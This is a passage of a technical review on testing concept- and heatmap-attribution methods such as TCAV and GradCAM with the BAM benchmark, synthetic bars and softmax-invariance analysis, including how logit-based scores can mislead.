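One could now look up the dog's score in the scene model and require it to be low. But a method that returns zero for everything would pass, and methods use different scales, so 0.2 may be a high score for one method and a low score for another. Yang and Kim's answer is to measure relative importance. They don't claim to know exactly how important the dog is to either model, only that it is much more important to the object model. (The first version of their benchmark had "with Ground Truth" in its title, as PyPI's *BIM* page records. The later title speaks of "relative feature importance" instead.)

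A heatmap gives one value per pixel, so it first has to be turned into a score for the concept. Yang and Kim keep the positive values, rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and average it over the pixels of the object. If $e_i(f, x)$ is the value at pixel $i$ for model $f$ and picture $x$, and $c$ is the object's region, containing $|c|$ pixels, the region's score is

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} e_i(f, x)$$

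A dog of four pixels with values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.5. Averaging $g_c$ over all correctly classified pictures gives the concept's overall score, $G_c(f)$. Leaving out misclassified pictures keeps the model's errors from counting against the attribution method. TCAV already returns one score per concept, so it needs no heatmap.

The model contrast score (MCS) is the difference between the concept's scores in a model that needs it, $f_1$, and a model that does not, $f_2$:

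$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

Suppose the dog's region scores 0.5 and 0.7 in two pictures under the object model, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the same pictures under the scene model. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the MCS is 0.4. A method that always returns zero gets an MCS of 0, and so does an edge detector, because it draws the same outline of the dog for both models.

The ten dog models give a series of such contrasts, where $f_1$ is the model for some $k$ below 1 and $f_2$ is the model for $k = 1$. Yang and Kim calculate the correlation between this series and the loss of accuracy in the table above. This is a loose measure, because a score that fell by the same amount with every added class would miss the step entirely but still have a correlation of 0.87 with those losses. A score that stayed constant up to 0.6 and then stayed constant at a lower value from 0.7 would reach 0.97.

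### Comparing two pictures in one model

The input dependence rate (IDR) needs only the scene model. The scene model does slightly better without the objects, so Yang and Kim infer that an object is less important to it than the piece of scenery the object covers. The region should therefore get a lower score when the object is there than when the original scenery is visible:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } g_c(f, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f, x_{\text{without}})}{\text{number of pictures}}$$

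Both scores come from the same region, and only correctly classified pictures count. An invented example with four pictures:

| Picture | Region with the dog | Same region without the dog | Lower with the dog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |

The IDR is 75%, and Yang and Kim interpret the remaining 25% as the method's rate of false positives. Random regions give about 50%.

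However, a perfect method might not reach 100%. Yang and Kim write that the scene model became more confident without the object in 86.7% of pictures, but their table lists 79.5% for the scene model and 86.7% for the object model when the scene is removed. With either figure, there is no clear evidence in more than a tenth of the pictures that the covered scenery mattered more than the object. An IDR of 85% may therefore be as good as one of 95%.

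### Adding a patch that changes nothing

For the input independence rate (IIR), the tester constructs a patch that barely changes the model's output and checks whether the explanation changes. The test works for any model whose gradients are available, including one that has never seen a planted object. Yang and Kim used a model trained only on scenes.

They start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent to find a patch $\delta$ that minimises

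$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 - \eta_1 \lVert \delta \rVert_2 + \mathcal{R}$$

The first term keeps all of the model's logits close to their original values. The second term, weighted by $\eta_1$, rewards a large change to the picture, since otherwise the best patch would be no patch. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the patch. The search must also stay close to the original dog pixels, so that the result still looks like a dog to a person. In one example, the logit vector has a length of 31.9, and adding the patch moves it by only 0.2.

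The IIR is the share of pictures in which the region's score changes by less than a threshold $t$:

$$\frac{|g_c(f, x + \delta) - g_c(f, x)|}{g_c(f, x)} < t$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ at 10% because they could clearly see larger changes in some of the heatmaps. If a region's score goes from 0.40 to 0.42, the change is 5% and the picture counts as a success. A change from 0.20 to 0.30 is 50%, so that picture counts as a failure. With only these two pictures, the IIR would be 50%.

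None of these metrics is enough on its own. A heatmap with 0.5 at every pixel would have a perfect IIR of 100%, since it never changes, but its IDR and MCS would both be 0.

The IIR can also penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a piece of scenery adds 1 to the class's logit, and the patch that covers it has an ear that adds 3 and a tail that subtracts 2. The output stays the same because the patch as a whole also adds 1, even though its individual pixels have different effects. Yang and Kim keep only the positive values, so an accurate heatmap would show an increase in that region.

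### How the methods did

Yang and Kim scored TCAV and several heatmap methods, including integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from a blank picture to the actual one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures.

| Method | MCS, object model against scene model | MCS as $k$ rises | IDR | IIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | highest | highest correlation with the accuracy loss | does not apply | does not apply |
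| GradCAM | close second | close second | among the two best | among the two best |
| Plain gradients | low | changes little | among the two best | among the two best |
| Guided Backpropagation | low | hardly changes | worse | poor, highlights the patch |
| Integrated gradients | low | changes little | worse | poor, highlights the patch |

IDR and IIR compare explanations of individual pictures, whereas TCAV gives one score for a whole class. TCAV's good result therefore comes only from the contrast between models, and IDR and IIR can't be used to compare TCAV with GradCAM.

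Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog at every $k$, much as it had still outlined objects after Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network. In the IIR test, most methods other than GradCAM and plain gradients raised the harmless patch's score far too much in over 80% of the pictures. Yang and Kim suspect this is because methods such as integrated gradients multiply by the input, which makes a patch that is easy to see in the picture easy to see in the heatmap too.

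Plain gradients did well on IDR and IIR but had a low MCS. They rarely highlighted the dog in the scene model, but didn't highlight it much more in the object model either. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on the task. Plain gradients could suit someone who mainly wants to avoid false positives, but would be a poor choice for comparing what two models rely on.

### The ideal contrast for TCAV

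Yang and Kim treat a higher MCS as better, but Schrouff and colleagues point out that this favors an incorrect result for TCAV. TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, so a correct score for the dog would be 1 in the object model and 0.5 in the scene model, and the ideal MCS is 0.5. An MCS above 0.5 requires the scene model's score to fall below neutral, which would be incorrect.

| Invented result | "Dog" in the object model | "Dog" in the scene model | MCS |
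|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong in the scene model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong in both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The middle row has the highest contrast even though its scene-model score is wrong, and the last row has the ideal contrast even though both scores are wrong. Reporting both scores next to the contrast makes these errors visible.

Even in BAM, the figure of 0.5 is questionable. Removing the object made the scene model more confident in roughly 80% or more of the pictures, so adding an object usually lowers its confidence a little, and TCAV counts small effects as much as large ones. If moving along the concept vector had the same effect as pasting in the object, the correct TCAV score would be about 0.2, and the ideal contrast would be closer to 0.8. The figure of 0.5 requires a concept that can be changed without covering up anything the model uses.

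Schrouff and colleagues also had to decide which of the ten scene classes to use. They took the highest score:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,C}(F_1) - \max_k \mathrm{TCAV}_{k,C}(F_2)$$

The first term is the score of concept $C$ for its own class in the object model $F_1$, and in the second term $k$ runs over the classes of the scene model $F_2$. Taking the highest score over these classes finds a false positive in any of them, but it also picks out the largest chance fluctuation. If ten independent scores scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.65 on average. An unbiased method would then have a contrast of 0.35.

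The choice of layers can push the contrast the other way. Yang and Kim calculated TCAV scores in several layers of the network, discarded those that failed a significance test at the 1% level, and averaged the rest. For a concept the model uses, this removes unreliable layers. For a shared concept, it tends to remove the layers with the right answer, since scores near 0.5 are likely to fail the test. Suppose "dog" scores 0.50, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.10 in four layers of the scene model, and only the last is significant. The average of all four is 0.40, but the published score would be 0.10. If "dog" scores 0.95 in the object model, the contrast rises from 0.55 to 0.85. A tester should report every layer, or choose one before seeing the scores.

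### Repeating the test with new concept vectors

Schrouff and colleagues reran the BAM comparison with new models and relearned the concept vectors many times from resampled pictures. Their results for "dog" in ResNet50 show how much TCAV's contrast depends on which pictures are sampled. The ranges contain the middle 95% of the results. The last column is for integrated sensitivity with a baseline that subtracts a fixed amount of the concept vector.

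| Layer, from early to late | TCAV: median MCS (range) | Integrated sensitivity: median MCS (range) |
|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| conv4 | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| conv5 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
| last | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |

In the two late layers, TCAV's contrast ranges from 0 to 1, although the models and the concept stay the same. The median is 1, the highest possible contrast, which by the formula above requires "dog" to score 1 in the object model and 0 for every class of the scene model. These results make TCAV's first place in Yang and Kim's ranking much less convincing.

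One reason may be that the scene model's activations contain too little information about dogs to learn a good concept vector. Schrouff and colleagues measured how well linear classifiers could identify the objects from a network's activations. In EfficientNet, the other architecture they tested, the classifiers did this well only in the deep layers of the object model, and results for ResNet50 were similar. The "dog" vector in the scene model then represents dogs poorly, and its score partly reflects whatever else the vector picked up. Along with the scores, a tester should report how well the concept classifier performs on new pictures in both models.

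Integrated sensitivity was much more stable in the late layers, but its contrasts aren't comparable with TCAV's, or even with each other if the baselines differ. The contrast for "dog" in the last layer is 0.17 instead of 0.75 with a black picture as the baseline, and 0.05 with a baseline that leaves the model maximally uncertain.

### Scales, rankings and natural photographs

Heatmap methods have a similar problem with scale. Li and colleagues ran five of them on eBAM and published the scores behind each contrast. These are the results of three methods for ResNet50:

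| Method | Object region, object model | Object region, scene model | MCS | Ratio of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 |
| Plain gradients | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 |

GradCAM has by far the highest MCS, mostly because all of its values are high. Relative to the size of those values, it distinguishes the two models least. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, gives the object almost 12 times as much importance in the object model as in the other model.

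Li and colleagues therefore proposed the model contrast ratio, which compares the region's share of all the importance in the heatmap rather than its average value. On this measure, GradCAM drops from first to last for ResNet50, scoring 0.205 against 0.653 for contrastive excitation backpropagation. This seems to be because GradCAM's heatmap for ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so some of the dog's importance spills into the surrounding scenery. In VGG16, an older network where the map has 14 by 14 cells, GradCAM comes second.

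GradCAM also did worse on IDR for ResNet50 than in Yang and Kim's test, while plain gradients again did well. Li and colleagues also saw rankings change with training settings, even when the architecture and metric stayed the same. They doubt that a ranking from BAM or eBAM would hold for other data.

Yang and Kim concede that results on pasted pictures are not guaranteed to carry over to natural photographs, but they regard BAM as an easier test and argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. This is a good reason to take failures seriously. It gives much less support to a method that passes, because concepts in natural photographs overlap, occur together and lack sharp borders. BAM may even be the harder test for a method that tends to highlight edges. Such a method will do badly on cut-outs with hard outlines, but might do less badly on photographs where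 a dog blends into the background.

Yeh and colleagues also note that the comparison covers only the concepts and models in the benchmark. A hospital that wants to know whether a method can be trusted on its own X-ray classifier has to plant a concept in X-rays and train new models. This takes a moderate amount of training. The 13 trained models in Yang and Kim's package can be used to test any number of attribution methods, whereas tests that delete the highlighted pixels and retrain the network need new models for every method.

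Later researchers have also used BAM for other purposes. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) uses original and transformed BAM pictures to compare the heatmaps of a self-explaining model with those of separate explanation methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, lists BAM among the datasets for fair representation learning, where it is useful to control how strongly an object is associated with a scene.

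*XAI-Units* (2025), a newer benchmark, pairs each dataset with a model whose formula is known and derives the correct attributions from that formula, so there is no need to find out what a trained model uses. These attributions are exact for a given baseline input. But they concern individual input features, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a concept vector represents the right concept.

### Coloured bars: a smaller alternative

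Simple synthetic images, rather than 100,000 photographs, are enough for the most basic test of a concept score. Schrouff and colleagues used red and green bars, horizontal or vertical, on noisy black images of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained one model to classify the bars by orientation, for which colour is a concept shared at equal rates across the classes, and another to classify them by colour, for which orientation is the shared concept.

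This design makes it easy to check that a concept has no effect. The tester changes the colour of a bar, leaves everything else the same, and records how far the output moves. If $F$ is the orientation model's probability for "vertical", the effect of colour is the average over all test pictures of

$$|F(x_{\text{red}}) - F(x_{\text{green}})|$$

Schrouff and colleagues obtained an average absolute change in output of 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. This is stronger evidence than BAM's accuracies because it averages absolute changes. Recolouring a bar also doesn't hide any of it, so 0.5 is a suitable expected score for TCAV.

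The two models also provide different tests of a method. Schrouff and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could read each concept from the activations, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Concept and model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in the orientation model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Orientation in the colour model | 59.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 |

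The orientation model encodes colour perfectly in every layer but barely uses it. A method that measures whether a concept is encoded, rather than whether it is used, will therefore give colour a high score. In the colour model, orientation can barely be read, so the linear classifier returns a nearly arbitrary direction. The colour model therefore tests whether the method detects that it has no usable concept vector.

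A good result on the bars also means less because the bars are so simple. Red and green are natural opposites, so the choice of reference images is obvious, but it rarely is for concepts like "dog" or "striped". The layers are also small, and Schrouff and colleagues found that concept vectors become less reliable when there are few example pictures relative to the size of the layer. When they reduced the number of examples per unit from 30 to 0.1, the contrast for integrated sensitivity on the bars fell from about 45% to 15%.

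## High scores from explaining one class output at a time

Schrouff and colleagues checked their coloured bars by measuring how much changing the colour changed the model's probabilities. TCAV's formula instead measures the rate at which a single class's logit changes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a concept that raises all of them equally has no effect on the prediction. Yet its sensitivity is positive for every class, so it gets a TCAV score of 1 for each, even if the concept vector represents the concept perfectly.

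### The part that cancels

If a concept raises every logit by the same amount $t$, the increase drops out of the softmax formula:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_k}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The increase may differ from picture to picture, as long as all the classes share it.

To find out what a concept does to a probability, it is easiest to differentiate the logarithm:

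$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Let $S_j$ be the sensitivity of class $j$'s logit to the concept. Moving along the concept vector changes the first term at the rate $S_k$. By the chain rule, the second term changes at the rate

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j} S_j}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \sum_j p_j S_j$$

so the log-probability changes at the rate

$$D_k = S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j$$

The sum is the average sensitivity of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. $D_k$ is the contrast between class $k$ and that average. Now split each sensitivity into a common part $u$ and a remainder $r_j$, so that $S_j = u + r_j$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average contains exactly one $u$, which cancels:

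$$D_k = (u + r_k) - \Big(u + \sum_j p_j r_j\Big) = r_k - \sum_j p_j r_j$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the probability itself changes at the rate $p_k D_k$. Since $p_k$ is positive, this rate has the same sign as the rate for the log-probability, so the TCAV score is the same whichever of the two it is based on.

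### An example with three classes

Many networks compute each logit as a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the logits, plus a constant. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that every image then has the same sensitivity in that layer, equal to the dot product of the class's weights and the concept vector. The TCAV score is 1 if this product is positive and 0 otherwise.

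The table lists these products, or concept weights, for three classes A, B and C. The contrasts are for an image to which the model gives equal probabilities.

| Concept weights (A, B, C) | TCAV scores from logits | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |

With weights of 2, 2 and 2, the concept has no effect on the prediction, but all three classes score 1. They also score 1 with weights of 3, 2 and 1, although the concept now makes A more likely and C less likely. Subtracting 2 or 4 from each weight gives the remaining rows. Three models with identical probabilities for every image could have weights that differ in this way, and their TCAV scores would range from all 1 to all 0.

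The contrasts depend on the probabilities, so they can vary between images even in this layer. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the contrast for B is $p_C - p_A$, which is positive for an image that the model is more likely to mistake for C than for A, and negative in the opposite case. The contrast for A is $p_B + 2p_C$, which is positive for every image.

Researchers have mostly studied this property of softmax in connection with heatmaps. Applying it to TCAV is a small inference, because TCAV's sensitivity is the logit gradient multiplied by the concept vector. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for the effects of concepts on text models, comes close to making this inference. It notes that TCAV uses logit gradients, whereas the effects it measures are differences between probabilities. To address this, it passes the sensitivities through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from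 −1 to 1. This changes the scale but doesn't remove the part shared by all classes. Sensitivities of 2, 2 and 2 become 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96, even though the effect on the probabilities is 0.

### Identical predictions, different explanations

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the problem in its most general form. Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit changes each logit gradient by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything, but doesn't change the probabilities, the training loss or the loss gradients. They conclude that a logit gradient is meaningless on its own.

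Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network of this kind by modifying VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. GradCAM heatmaps based on the logits then highlighted the top left corner of a football picture, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same, as did the model's outputs.

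Further training would not repair this network, because the added connection has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could tamper with a public model in this way and users would hardly notice. The same kind of change should work on TCAV. Adding a large multiple of the activations' component along the "dog" vector to every logit would give "dog" a score of 1 for every class, and subtracting it would give 0.

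A single layer is enough to produce the effect. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on top of networks with fixed weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes a probe without changing its predictions or loss. The researchers compared two probes that differed only in this way, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a heatmap method that passes a class's output backwards through the network. The test image was a grid of pictures from different classes, and the class to explain was "bighorn", a wild sheep. LRP placed 65.7% of the positive importance on the right picture for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

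The loss is the same for both probes, so training cannot favour either. Gairola and colleagues therefore tried binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Raising all the logits then makes the wrong classes more probable and increases the loss, so the training data determine the common part. Probes trained with this loss had heatmaps that located objects better, across several attribution methods and networks with very different kinds of pretraining.

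### How large the common part is in ordinary networks

The altered networks show that the common part can be arbitrarily large, but not that it usually is. There is reason to expect it to be small in the last layer. The derivative of the usual softmax loss with respect to a class's logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class, and these add up to 0. With plain gradient descent, the updates to the classes' weight vectors also add up to 0, so the average weight vector keeps its random initial value. If a concept has the same weight for every class, that weight is the dot product of the concept vector and this initial average, which tends to be small when there are many classes.

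However, TCAV ignores the size of the weights, so weights of 0.001 for every class give the same score of 1 as weights of 2. A shared concept's class-specific weights should be close to 0, so the sign of a tiny component common to all classes may decide its score.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found a common part in unmodified networks. They studied two ResNet-152 image classifiers, one with standard training and one trained on images perturbed to cause errors (adversarial training). They trained a generator to reconstruct an image from its logits alone, then added the same constant to all the logits. With the adversarially trained classifier, this mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. The effect was weaker with the standard classifier.

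They also brightened real images and measured the common shift in the logits. The shift varied with brightness in both networks, and more regularly in the adversarially trained one. Teterwak and colleagues point out that training does not encourage this relationship. The shifts they used for the reconstructions were small, at most 0.3 for the adversarially trained network and 0.1 for the standard one.

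Brightness, contrast and sharpness are typical shared concepts, so their scores are the most likely to be misleading. "Bright" could score close to 1 or close to 0 for every class because of a shift that leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the adversarially trained network was less confident about blurry, low-contrast images, so sharpening a picture may make its leading class more probable, whichever class that is. A high score for "sharp" in every class would then be correct, even with contrasts between classes.

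A common part might also explain one of Schrouff and colleagues' results for BAM. In the last layer of ResNet50, the median model contrast score of 1 meant that "dog" scored 0 for all ten scene classes, as in the bottom row of the table above. If only weighted sums follow the layer, contrasts cannot all be negative, because the largest concept weight is never below the average.

A concept can also be shared by only the classes that compete for an image. Suppose the weights are 2, 2 and −4, and an image has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0. The concept doesn't help decide between A and B, and both contrasts are about 0, but both logit-based scores are 1. The argument about gradient descent doesn't rule this case out, because the average weight is 0. Heatmaps have long had this problem. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP produced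 almost the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a picture of both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

### What TCAV programs differentiate

Whether a user runs into this problem depends on the software. The official TCAV code differentiates the loss, $-\log p_k$, instead of the logit, so the common part cancels, although it does not in the published formula. The derivative is $-D_k$, and the code then reverses the sign. A comment in the code, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays*, explains that the gradient points in the direction that decreases the class's probability.

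Other programs follow the formula. The documentation for DEEL-AI's Xplique library defines the sensitivity with the logit but describes a positive influence as one that increases the class's probability. The example with weights of 2, 2 and 2 shows that a positive sensitivity need not increase the probability. Schnoor and colleagues also use a single logit in α-TCAV. Their smoother way of counting signs doesn't help here, because a sensitivity of 2 is clearly positive.

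By default, Captum differentiates the model's output for the chosen class, which is a logit if the model ends in logits and a probability if it ends in softmax. Adding a log-softmax step to the end of a model that returns logits is therefore enough to switch from logits to contrasts.

An implementation can also apply softmax twice by mistake. In 2019 the GitHub user Gareth001 adapted the official code to another software library in a way that feeds the model's probabilities into a loss that expects logits. The common part still cancels, and the signs are also correct with the two classes in that example. With three or more classes, some signs could be wrong.

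The same model, images and concept vector can give opposite results depending on the choice of output. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, class C scores 1 if the program uses logits and 0 if it uses probabilities.

### Explaining the probability

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested the switch to probabilities by repeating the experiments of a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang. That paper proposed a weighted contrast, which subtracts the other classes' gradients in proportion to their probabilities. For a concept's sensitivity, it would be

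$$W_k = S_k - \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_k} S_j$$

This is closely related to the contrast above, since $D_k = (1 - p_k) W_k$.

Eriksson and colleagues tested four explanations on nine image classifiers by changing the pixels very slightly in the direction each one gave. One was the gradient of the class's logit. The others subtracted from it the average gradient of the other classes, the gradient of the highest-scoring other class, or a weighted sum of the other classes' gradients. Moving the pixels along the plain gradient or the version with the average subtracted mainly raised the class's logit, while moving them along either of the other two raised its probability and the classifier's accuracy.

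They also trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 200 species of bird and selected pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, this species had 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that GradCAM marked as evidence for the second species. Its share rose to 46.1% with heatmaps based on the logit and to 75.9% with heatmaps based on the probability.

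Eriksson and colleagues remark that this outcome is unsurprising, because the tests measure success by the probability, and one of the explanations is the gradient of that probability. The experiments still confirm that the two gradients highlight different parts of a picture. But subtracting the average of the other classes barely changed the bird heatmaps. It would have removed a large part shared by all 200 species, so the shared part was probably small in this network, and the overlap that mattered was between a few similar species.

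One drawback of using the probability is that $D_k$ contains the factor $1 - p_k$, so it shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes confident. At a probability of 0.999, $D_k$ is a thousandth of $W_k$. The sign does not change, so TCAV is unaffected in exact arithmetic, but a score that uses the size of the sensitivity would make a confident model look insensitive to everything.

Rounding can also affect the sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed probability becomes exactly 1 once a class's logit is about 17 above the others. The term for the class's own logit then becomes 0, but small negative terms for the other classes remain, so weights of 2, 2 and 2 give a slightly negative result instead of 0. Computing $W_k$ directly from the logits avoids both problems. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend using the probability, but suggest that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as GradCAM,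 may do better with logits. Methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, are less affected because the model is usually not saturated along the whole path.

The benefit also depends on how close the decision is. Eriksson and colleagues selected bird pictures in which no other species seriously rivalled the leading one, which had an average probability of 98.5%. Keeping only the favourable regions gave 98.1% with the logit and 97.9% with the probability. They suggest that the many unlikely classes largely cancel one another in the weighted sum, leaving an explanation close to the original.

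### Choosing a rival class

The difference between two logits, $z_k - z_j$, also removes the common part, and it does not saturate. Its sensitivity is simply $S_k - S_j$. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use this idea for heatmaps whose values add up to the logit. One can add any pattern to the heatmaps of all the classes without changing the prediction, but the difference between two classes' heatmaps stays the same. These differences also contain everything needed to calculate the probability:

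$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

Setpal and Liu wanted to train image classifiers to rely less on the background. If they had penalised the background of a single class's heatmap, the network could have reduced the penalty by shifting all the heatmaps together, without changing its predictions. So they penalised the background differences between classes' heatmaps, and their networks became more accurate on objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

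The drawback is that the result depends on the rival class. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the concept has a sensitivity of −1 for B against A and +1 for B against C. "Striped" should matter much more for telling a zebra from a horse than for telling it from a tiger. A model with 1,000 classes has 999 differences for each class. Using only the strongest rival for each image leaves one difference, but the rival then varies between images. Subtracting the average of all the classes avoids the choice but gives irrelevant classes as much influence as close rivals. With weights of 2, 2 and −4, the average is 0, so A would still have a contrast of 2 for an image that could only be A or B, even though the concept has the same weight for both.

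This matters less for the shared-concept test than for ordinary use, because a concept without influence should have a difference of about 0 for every pair of classes. A tester can check all the pairs, and any large difference needs an explanation. If the logit sensitivities are all clearly positive, or all clearly negative, while the differences are close to 0, the part common to all the logits causes the extreme scores. A two-class model with a single logit and a sigmoid needs no correction, since that logit already represents the difference between the classes.

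Another option is to change the output layer. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) keep the original layer for predictions, train a copy of it with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and draw the heatmaps from the copy. They tested this with two networks and five heatmap methods on two photo collections, one of birds and one of cars. They masked each picture with its heatmap and measured how much confidence the model lost. The loss was smaller with the copy in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For the simplest method on car pictures, it fell from 48.9% to 3.8% in ResNet-50 but rose from 31.5% to 43.6% in VGG-16. The copy has its own weights, so its heatmaps describe a different classifier from the one that makes the predictions, which is a serious drawback for someone auditing the original model.

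### When to use the raw logit

A high score based on the logit describes the logit correctly. It becomes a false positive only when someone takes it as a reason for the model's choice between classes. For some other questions, the logit is the right output to explain.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit heatmaps usually look sensible if logit gradients can be arbitrary. They suggest that $e^{z_k}$ roughly estimates, up to a constant factor, how common an image is within class $k$. If so, the logit gradient shows what would make the image more typical of the class, including features that other classes share. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, so that this implicit estimate fit the real images better. The gradients became more informative, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the fit worse made the gradients less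 informative.

On this view, "dog" could deserve a high logit-based score for "bamboo forest" in Yang and Kim's scene model, because every bamboo forest in the training set had a dog in it. The score would reflect what the model has come to associate with bamboo forests, not why it chose "bamboo forest" over "corn field". Even for these associations, the logit is only a rough guide, because ordinary training does not force it to estimate them.

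The raw logit is also appropriate for a model that predicts separately whether each class is present and can label one photograph both "zebra" and "elephant". In such a model, a concept that raises every logit makes every label more probable, so it should get a high score for all of them.

Anyone checking a score with an intervention has to measure the output that the score is meant to explain. When testing heatmaps by deleting pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit. If a dog raises all ten scene logits equally, removing it lowers all ten equally, and a tester who looked only at the logit for "bamboo forest" would wrongly conclude that the dog had influenced the classification.

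## High scores from counting signs and from sampling noise

Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes whatever a concept adds to every class equally. An unused concept should then have a sensitivity of about zero, but the computed value is almost never exactly zero because the concept vector is estimated from a limited number of images and always contains some error. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of that value, not its size.

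This would do little harm if the errors differed from image to image, since about half of the signs would then be positive. But the images of a class share one concept vector, and their gradients often point in similar directions. For example, a model might ignore the second unit of a two-unit layer, so that four images have gradients of (1, 0), (2, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). If only the second unit represents the concept, the correct concept vector is (0, 1).

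| Learned vector | Sensitivities | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.015, 0.005 | 1 |
| (−0.01, 1) | −0.01, −0.02, −0.015, −0.005 | 0 |

Each learned vector is only about half a degree off, yet the score is as far from 0.5 as it can be.

### Colour in the orientation model

Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise the orientation of coloured bars. TCAV found colour significant in two of its three layers, although changing a bar's colour hardly changed the output. When they relearned the concept vectors from resampled pictures, unused concepts usually scored 0 or 1 and seldom close to 0.5.

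The contrast scores show the size of this effect. For TCAV, they should be 0.5. The table gives medians, with the middle 95% of the resamples in brackets.

| Concept | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.93 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 0) | 1 (0 to 1) |
| Orientation | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) | 1 (0 to 1) |

The contrasts jump between 0 and 1 whether the unused concept is perfectly readable, like colour in the orientation model, or barely readable, like orientation in the colour model.

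The exception is colour in the second layer, where the contrast was 0 in nearly every resample. Both models must have given colour the same score there, presumably 1, since its sensitivities in that layer of the orientation model were positive. Repeating the analysis would not have exposed this error.

### Why more examples do not settle the vote

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector learned by logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of reference images. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate. But in most of their experiments, which covered photographs, tables, text and models that combine images with text, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this largely to "borderline points", images with a sensitivity so close to zero that its sign keeps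 changing.

With a neutral concept, every image can be borderline. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image as a normally distributed quantity,

$$S_N \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

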